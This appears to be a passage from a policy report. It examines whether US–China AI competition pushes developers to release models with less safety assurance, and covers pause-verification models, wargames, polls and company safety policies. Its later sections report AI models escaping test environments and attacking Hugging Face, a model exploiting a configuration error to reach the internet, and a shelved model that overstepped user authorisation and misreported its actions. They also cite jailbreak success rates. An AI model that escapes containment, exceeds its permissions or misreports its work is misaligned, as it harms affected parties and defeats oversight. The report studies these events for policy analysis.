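Fear of a permanent American lead could also make Beijing less willing to agree on limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good, so the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Early Chinese reactions to the pacing proposal were hostile. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called it a "Cold War tactic". Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that democracies alone can't govern risks on the scale Amodei describes, and calls for a United Nations process on verification.

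A lead in chips can help or hinder an agreement. It gives Washington something to offer or withhold, but only if Washington is willing to give up some of the lead. Paul Triolo's Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how many American policymakers treat the contest as zero-sum, in which whoever reaches AGI first wins. Policymakers who believe this have little reason to trade away any of the lead.

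### Why an agreed pause has a time limit

If both countries pause AI development together, neither falls behind. But each must be able to react in time if the other secretly resumes, and Gan shows that this gets harder the longer a pause lasts, because both countries keep adding chips while their AI doesn't advance. A country that breaks the agreement in the second year has more computing power than it would have had in the first, so it catches up sooner even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed.

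Gan values racing at 1.0 for each country and a mutual pause at 2.5, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it catches up before it is detected. If it is detected sooner, it gets 1.0, because the other country resumes racing. With a chance p of being detected in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so inspectors need at least that chance of detecting a cheating country before it catches up.

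Reaching 32% takes more inspection when they have less time. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will accept a loss of at most 1.5 from monitoring. The table shows an example with a 36-month pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the pause after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
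| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The value falls to 1.0 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. If monitoring cost half as much, they could keep cooperating until at least month 31.8. The example stops there because the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would never start cooperating. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

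If the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does, the pause becomes more valuable to both and can last longer, until month 25.5.

These dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan made up the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring. In the example, a cheating follower succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen level, even though in the same model the leader would still finish first after waiting out the whole pause. The example also assumes that China has a fixed 12 months to respond to American cheating. If that period shrinks as American computing power grows, the limit could come at month 12.4. If catching up takes eight months, as China's actual share of chips suggests, the limit would come at about month 4.

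Whether cooperation works also depends on how dangerous the race is. The example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The risk is much higher in Gan's main scenario, so the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, and its threat to restart wouldn't deter the follower. Cooperation then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a restart less dangerous.

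Even with enough monitoring for the agreement to hold, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. That much monitoring makes cheating not worth the risk, but a government that wanted to be almost certain of catching a cheat would need far more.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Gan's test case is Plan A, a proposal by AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters.

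Checking a declared site is fairly easy. If 1% of its chips were missing or different from those on the list, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one discrepancy. Inspectors would also establish facts that satellite images can't show, such as which chips are in the racks at Huawei's Horinger site.

Finding undeclared chips is harder. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 110 megawatts if it were as efficient as OpenAI's data centres, or 210 megawatts if it were as efficient as Horinger, and it would need cooling equipment that satellites can see. But an owner could split the chips among many ordinary buildings, although training a large model would then be slower. Past sales don't provide a reliable total to check against either, because estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China vary widely. New chips would be easier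 to track because only a few factories make them.

A small secret programme could be enough to catch up if it mostly copied the leader. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research needs only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the leader had as much as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of Horinger. A bigger programme would catch up sooner but be easier to find, though in the model inspectors are equally likely to find either.

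Governments may also refuse to let inspectors in, because inspections that prove compliance can reveal military secrets. Gan leaves out this risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Chip counts would then become less and less useful for judging what a country could build.

### What one country can do alone

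Without an agreement, the leader can still try to make its rival less afraid. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint is meant to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks first, and it doesn't require slower development.

Promises are easy to make, and a country that expected to dominate the world might not care about its reputation afterwards. Spending money to show good faith is also weak evidence of it, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount to avoid an attack until it was ready. Patell and Guest think it more promising for the United States to place assets in escrow and lose them if it breaks its word. But the gains from dominance could exceed any deposit, and a later president might have different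 goals.

The United States could also have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Other governments would then need to know that there were no secret models without this rule, which might again require tracking large amounts of compute to rule out hidden data centres.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassuring a rival is very difficult if it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure, because several modest measures might then be enough to prevent an attack.

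### Growth targets and an agreed pause

A target for more computing power works against an agreed pause, because growth in compute shortens the time to respond. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, about as fast as OpenAI's grew in 2024 and 2025. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If it stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause.

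China's 2030 goal is modest by this standard. At the 37% annual growth needed to meet it, research speed in the model would double about every 4.4 years, compared with about every year and a half at the 146% growth of the year to September 2026. The goal would help an agreement last if China treated 9,800 EFLOPS as a ceiling instead of a minimum.

Official capacity figures could also help inspectors start verifying an agreement, but only if they listed the number and type of chips at each site, not just a national total. The United States would have to provide the same list, although private companies own most of its AI chips and treat many details of their data centres as trade secrets.

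## Simulation games and opinion surveys

Real officials and executives can panic, copy each other and misread their rivals, unlike the competitors in mathematical models. Researchers have studied this by asking people to act out a crisis or compete for money in a simple race. Pollsters have also asked the public how it weighs safety against beating China.

### Games about a US–China crisis

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators ran 43 games over four years and found that players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and that cybersecurity failures or sudden crises could change the course of a game. Because the game is designed to simulate a race, its results are little evidence of how often countries would start one.

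RAND's Two Moonshots exercise comes closer to testing a national target. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which players advised the US president. The players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support.

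Players often recommended investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

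Players responded to the same Chinese programme with nearly opposite recommendations, which suggests that a rival's response depends heavily on what its officials already believe about AGI. But every group heard about the programme, so there is no way to tell what players would have recommended without it. Some might have relaxed energy rules just because an American company needed power. A crash programme to reach AGI in a year is also far more alarming than a five-year plan for data centres.

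Two Moonshots is part of a larger series. Rich Girven of the RAND team counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had 13 or 14 players. The number of runs has since grown to hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises suit that aim well because they can reveal gaps before officials face a real crisis, such as the lack of a way to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

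Games are much weaker evidence of how often something would happen. According to a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website, most wargames described as analytic have too few control runs and don't properly account for bias or chance. Even if all six Two Moonshots groups had recommended speeding up, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar groups that would do so would be 54% to 100%. Players also know that nobody will lose a job, an election or a war because of their decisions.

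### A race in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments use simpler rules and more people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people who competed online in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose "Safe" or "Unsafe". Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, such as 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points. Tied players split the prize.

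A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules strongly reward choosing Unsafe at least once. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize, and even in the 90% group the risk of a setback is only 10%, so the average result is about 99 points. Unsafe was common in every group, as these incentives would suggest, so it is more useful to look at when people chose it.

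Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns.

The strongest pattern was that players tended to follow their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

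The effect of falling behind is less certain, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a one-step lead lowered a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The results therefore give only modest support to mathematical models that predict more caution from a leader with a larger margin.

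The experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, while an AI catastrophe would hurt many others. The participants were members of an online research panel, 44% of them from South Africa, rather than developers or officials.

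Players could see their rival's latest move and progress, whereas a national target shows only what a government intends. If developers behave like these players, a rival's release of a poorly tested model would probably affect them more than its plans for data centres.

### What Americans say about safety and China

Americans want both safe AI and a lead over China, and polls give different impressions of which matters more. Gallup asked about safety rules that would slow AI down, without setting them against a Chinese lead. The polling firm Change Research mentioned China in its survey of 2,702 registered voters, which Swartz describes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Politico asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind, in a poll summarised by Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. In an AP-NORC poll, reported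 by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, people rated each goal separately.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% keep the rules, 9% prefer speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or protect the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether slowing down is acceptable if the country may fall behind | Split |
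| AP-NORC, October 2026 | None, each goal rated separately | About 80% call human control very important, about half say so of innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China |

Support for safety looks weaker when a question spells out what the country might lose. In the Politico poll, people were split even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But the polls also differ in other ways. For example, Gallup asked about keeping rules, while Change Research asked about stricter ones. These results therefore can't show how much of the difference in support comes from mentioning a rival.

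Some pollsters and sponsors also have a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but the institute campaigns on AI policy, and few people would reject an off switch that had no drawbacks. A coalition of artists' organisations paid for the poll in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026). However, the AP-NORC and Gallup results point the same way, so sponsorship can't fully explain the findings.

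Estimates of how many Americans care about leading in AI vary just as much. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated its importance at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 43% called it extremely or very important. Much of this gap probably comes from the scales, since a 6 out of 10 could easily mean "somewhat important". Pew also found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called American leadership important. Neither question measured what people would give up for it.

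Pew found that three times as many Americans say China is ahead of the United States in AI as say the reverse, although the United States leads in both chips and models. A headline about China's 2030 goal would reach many people who already believe their country is losing. It might confirm their fear, or it might change little because they already have it.

Public opinion doesn't determine policy. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it, yet he opposed a slowdown.

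### Testing the arguments on people

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the opinions people already hold. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), all the American respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random. One quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two, which quoted Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking respectively, warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.

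The call to stay ahead of China made no clear difference. The article quoting Musk reduced support for more military AI by 27%, but the one quoting Hawking had no such effect, although it gave a similar warning. Three articles and two questions gave six chances to find an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be about 26%, so the Musk result needs repeating.

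The experiment also can't show how the idea of a race affects people, because even participants who were given no article had just read about a race, and the idea may already have had its full effect on them. Of those who wanted cooperation with China, 29% also wanted more investment in military AI, so many saw no conflict between the two policies.

### Chinese opinion and expert opinion

The best recent comparison of Chinese and American public opinion comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations with randomly varied features, such as whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether they were national or international.

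Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety. Americans had one of the strongest preferences. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so it shows neither that they prefer safety nor that they are indifferent to it. They were among the most supportive of AI regulation in general.

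Respondents in the United States and China were the only ones surveyed who did not favour international regulation. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Any agreement to limit computing power would need some international regulation, so the lack of support for it may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of concern about safety. However, the regulations in the survey never mentioned a rival, so the results don't show how either public would choose if safety meant falling behind.

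Survey answers from China need extra caution because respondents may hesitate to criticise official priorities. Wang (2026) also argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that state control keeps the country's debate about AI quiet, and that this silence does not mean people agree. A Jamestown Foundation survey of students at elite Chinese universities found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but the students also strongly supported government regulation.

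The evidence on experts is older. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), machine-learning researchers rated the importance of managing risks from US–China competition at an average of 1.77 out of 3, compared with 2.52 among the American public. The average was 2.26 among researchers who had studied in China as undergraduates and 1.59 among those who had done so in Europe. Researchers may have given low ratings because they doubted that companies and governments could manage the risk, even if they thought it was real. They answered before ChatGPT and the broad American chip controls, so their views may have changed a great deal.

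### An experiment on national targets

No published study appears to have randomly varied a national computing target. A survey could do this cheaply. Respondents would say whether they support a proposed law requiring six months of safety tests before the release of a very powerful model. One group would read only about the law. A second would also read how much AI computing power China has now. A third would read that figure and China's goal of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. A fourth would read all of this and be told that the goal is less than half of what Nvidia will produce in 2026.

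Comparing the groups that did and did not see the goal would isolate the goal's effect on support for testing. The last group would show whether context removes that effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change from 50% support, the survey would need about 1,560 people in each group, or roughly 6,250 in all. Researchers could run the same survey in China with American figures.

Officials' and developers' reactions matter more here than the public's, and a crisis game could test them. Half the groups would play a scenario with a Chinese computing target, and the other half would play the same scenario without it. Each group would decide how much capacity to build and how many months of testing to require. If the target raised the share of groups that chose to speed up from 50% to 80%, researchers would need about 72 groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. RAND ran fewer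 games than that in the year Girven describes, and detecting a smaller effect would take many more groups.

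## What AI developers did about safety under competition

The most direct test of the fourth link, that developers release systems with less assurance of safety, is what AI developers have done when a delay could lose them customers. Surveys and games show only what people say they would do. Since 2025 the leading American companies have loosened some of their safety rules and have also held models back. They usually explained why, and their explanations show whether they were thinking of China, other American companies, or neither.

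### What counts as establishing safety

Before a release, a developer can state which abilities would make a model too dangerous without extra protection, finish its tests for those abilities, and let qualified outsiders check the results, although no test can prove that a model will never cause harm. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found similar elements in developers' own policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, oversight from inside and outside the company, and "full capability elicitation", which means that testers try to bring out everything a model can do. Without this, a company could complete a test by trying a few simple prompts for two days and still miss a dangerous ability that skilled users find within a month.

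OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior employees reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI can still sell a model that crosses a threshold. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, as Critical for cybersecurity.

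Thresholds only help if tests can show whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. When developers release a new model every few months, more powerful models will usually be available by the time a six-month study ends.

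### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

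Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. The third condition could also become easier to satisfy when it matters most, because once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may seem to add little danger. The clause names no country, so a release by DeepSeek could trigger it as easily as one by Google.

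Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its promise to pause if its protections were inadequate. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it no longer commits to doing alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

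In its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor that has or will soon have such a model also has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

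These promises don't cover a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation that people who worry about an AI race have in mind. Anthropic has not promised to wait in that case, but it would still have to publish its view of the risks and explain why the benefits justified them. If its argument relied heavily on the dangers that other companies were creating anyway, its board and a separate oversight trust would have to approve.

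Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave. It also cited unclear thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that no company could meet alone. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic did not name China or specify which competitors it meant in any of these explanations.

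China may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic wrote that policymakers had shifted toward AI competitiveness and economic growth, a shift that American politicians often justify by citing rivalry with China. The strictest security requirements are also meant to stop the most capable foreign state hackers from stealing a model. The threat of theft gives a company a reason to protect its models better, but no reason to release them sooner.

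thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Anthropic can reply that it now publishes risk reports every three to six months and must seek outside review when it withholds important information about a highly capable model. Still, the episode is better evidence about promises than about releases, since Anthropic changed the rule before it had to stop for it. The company has issued three more versions since then, the latest in May 2026. A rule that its author can rewrite every month or so is a weak constraint, even if each revision is sensible.

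### Shorter tests and a shorter government review

The best-documented case of shortened testing is also from April 2025. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. People familiar with the matter blamed competition with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which are all American companies. OpenAI published its revised framework a few days after the report.

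Developers can spend less time on testing without necessarily testing less, because software can now run many tests that people once did by hand. OpenAI's framework relies on a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower studies by experts. But automated tests mostly check for problems that someone has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

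Companies also change their tests for reasons unrelated to competition. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over good testing.

A Chinese release has hurried an American company at least once. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". Evidence of this kind is rarely more direct, although Altman didn't say that OpenAI would test those models less. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, within days, but it had already planned to do so in late January. Altman was responding to a finished model from a Chinese company, not to China's computing target for 2025, which had been public for more than three years.

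The clearest case of a decision-maker citing China is President Trump's delay of an order on government review of AI models. In May 2026 he was about to sign the order, under which developers would voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. A draft allowed 90 days for the review. According to PPC Land, Trump put off signing after objections from industry figures, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. Newsday reported that he told journalists at the time that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed in June allowed 30 days for the review, according to PPC Land.

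Trump didn't say which part of the draft he disliked, and the companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter wait. The effect on safety is also hard to judge because companies can decline to take part. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the order an important step but told CGTN (2026) that the government must be able to block dangerous releases. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for vetting models, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is.

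### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software first. In June it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

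Anthropic gave up about two months of wider sales, but it probably risked little of its lead. Epoch AI later estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. A company that far ahead can wait two months without losing its lead, as some of the mathematical models would predict. The case would be stronger evidence of restraint under competition if a rival had been about to release a model that was equally good at exploiting software flaws.

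In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its research. Monitoring its models took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

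OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse in tests than its predecessor at staying within what the user had authorised and at reporting truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

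OpenAI didn't choose the timing of the announcement, which could look like a public relations exercise because it came one day before AI executives were to meet Trump at the White House. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* notes that the Wall Street Journal broke the story. The sacrifice wasn't enormous, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, two to six weeks after the date OpenAI had planned for the shelved model.

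OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because existing customers were using so much capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers has less to gain from launching another popular model, but the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved this particular model after poor results on two alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

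In a November statement on managing these risks, OpenAI wrote that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases but makes it more confident when it does release a model, according to EconoTimes. A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment and another before the public can use it. Outside testers examine the most capable models. As described, this process comes close to establishing safety before release, although OpenAI still decides how strong the evidence must be.

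### Danger before release

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far stronger than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release them. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

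The report is evidence against the simplest version of the race claim, that companies release whatever they have as soon as it works. But an unreleased model can still do harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models improve, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments before any decision to release them.

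A race may also have its greatest effect on how companies use models internally. A company can put off selling a model while using it to write code and design experiments for the next one. The company loses some revenue, but its development slows little, and customers and outside researchers can't examine the model. Competition could therefore push companies to take more risks internally even while their public releases become more cautious.

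OpenAI has started to extend its standards to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it confirmed shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a structured argument like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are harder to make for AI, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

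### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

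1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

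The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, but it leaves open whether some of these measures should later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He also compared it to a corporate constitution, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

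If the companies keep their word, the third layer would give each of them some of the outside review needed to ensure a model is safe before release. But an auditor could find that every alarm works and every report reaches the board, while the company releases a model that other experts would consider too dangerous. The reported terms set no threshold at which a company must hold a model back.

The duties don't limit how fast the labs can develop AI, and in Gan's model, audits alone don't reduce the labs' incentive to hurry. But because six competitors accepted the same duties together, none can avoid an audit on the grounds that paying for it would put them behind the others. No Chinese company signed, but this puts the signatories at little disadvantage as long as the duties don't slow them down.

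### Chinese rules and practice

Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public AI services capable of influencing public opinion. American developers face no such legal duty before release. Chinese regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

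Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The thresholds and tests are explicit, and officials outside the company check the results. In these respects, the Chinese system comes closer than the American one to establishing safety before release.

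But most of the 31 risks concern a chatbot's output, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and false information. A model could pass even if it were very good at hacking or hiding its actions from its developers. The rules also exempt systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't cover the internal use that now worries American employees.

The assessment can be slow. In 2024 an employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times that the company had failed at first without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. The Chinese government may hold up its own companies' chatbots mainly for political control, but it evidently doesn't put speed above everything else.

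Voluntary commitments in China resemble the early American ones. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments that included testing their models. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more detailed framework with thresholds for severe risks. It covers similar dangers to American policies, but the companies that release China's best-known models didn't write it.

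DeepSeek published detailed safety tests of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. American companies have been late too. Google published its first safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI did best with a C+, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D or D−, about the same as Meta and xAI.

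Outside tests found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that wants people to choose American models, but a test by the network company Cisco also found weak safeguards. All 50 harmful prompts that Cisco tried on the original R1 succeeded. In the same test, 96% of attacks succeeded against Meta's Llama 3.1, so weak safeguards are not unique to Chinese models. Both tests are more than a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

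Llama and R1 are also both models that anyone can download. Their developers can't withdraw them, monitor their use or pass risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Testing before release therefore matters more for such models, which include many of the best Chinese ones.

A shortage of computing power seems to slow Chinese releases more than it hastens them. In February 2025 Reuters reported that DeepSeek wanted to release R2 earlier than May, as it had originally planned. Competition made the company want to hurry, but the model still hadn't appeared by the end of May, probably partly because a training run on Huawei's chips had failed.

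The same shortage could make releases less safe, because careful testing also uses chips. If a developer runs its models on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, monitoring at OpenAI's rate of 20% would take another 10,000. OpenAI can spare these more easily than a Chinese start-up that can't meet demand. More Chinese computing power would allow both more frequent releases and better testing, and developers would choose which to prioritize.

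### Which contest release decisions follow

The table shows whom the decision-makers, or the people who described their reasons, named in each of the main American cases.

| Date | Decision | Effect on caution | Competitors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI brings some releases forward | Unclear | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows weaker safeguards if a rival has them | Looser | Any leading developer |
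| April 2025 | OpenAI reportedly shortens testing | Looser | Meta, Google and xAI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Looser | Competitors in general |
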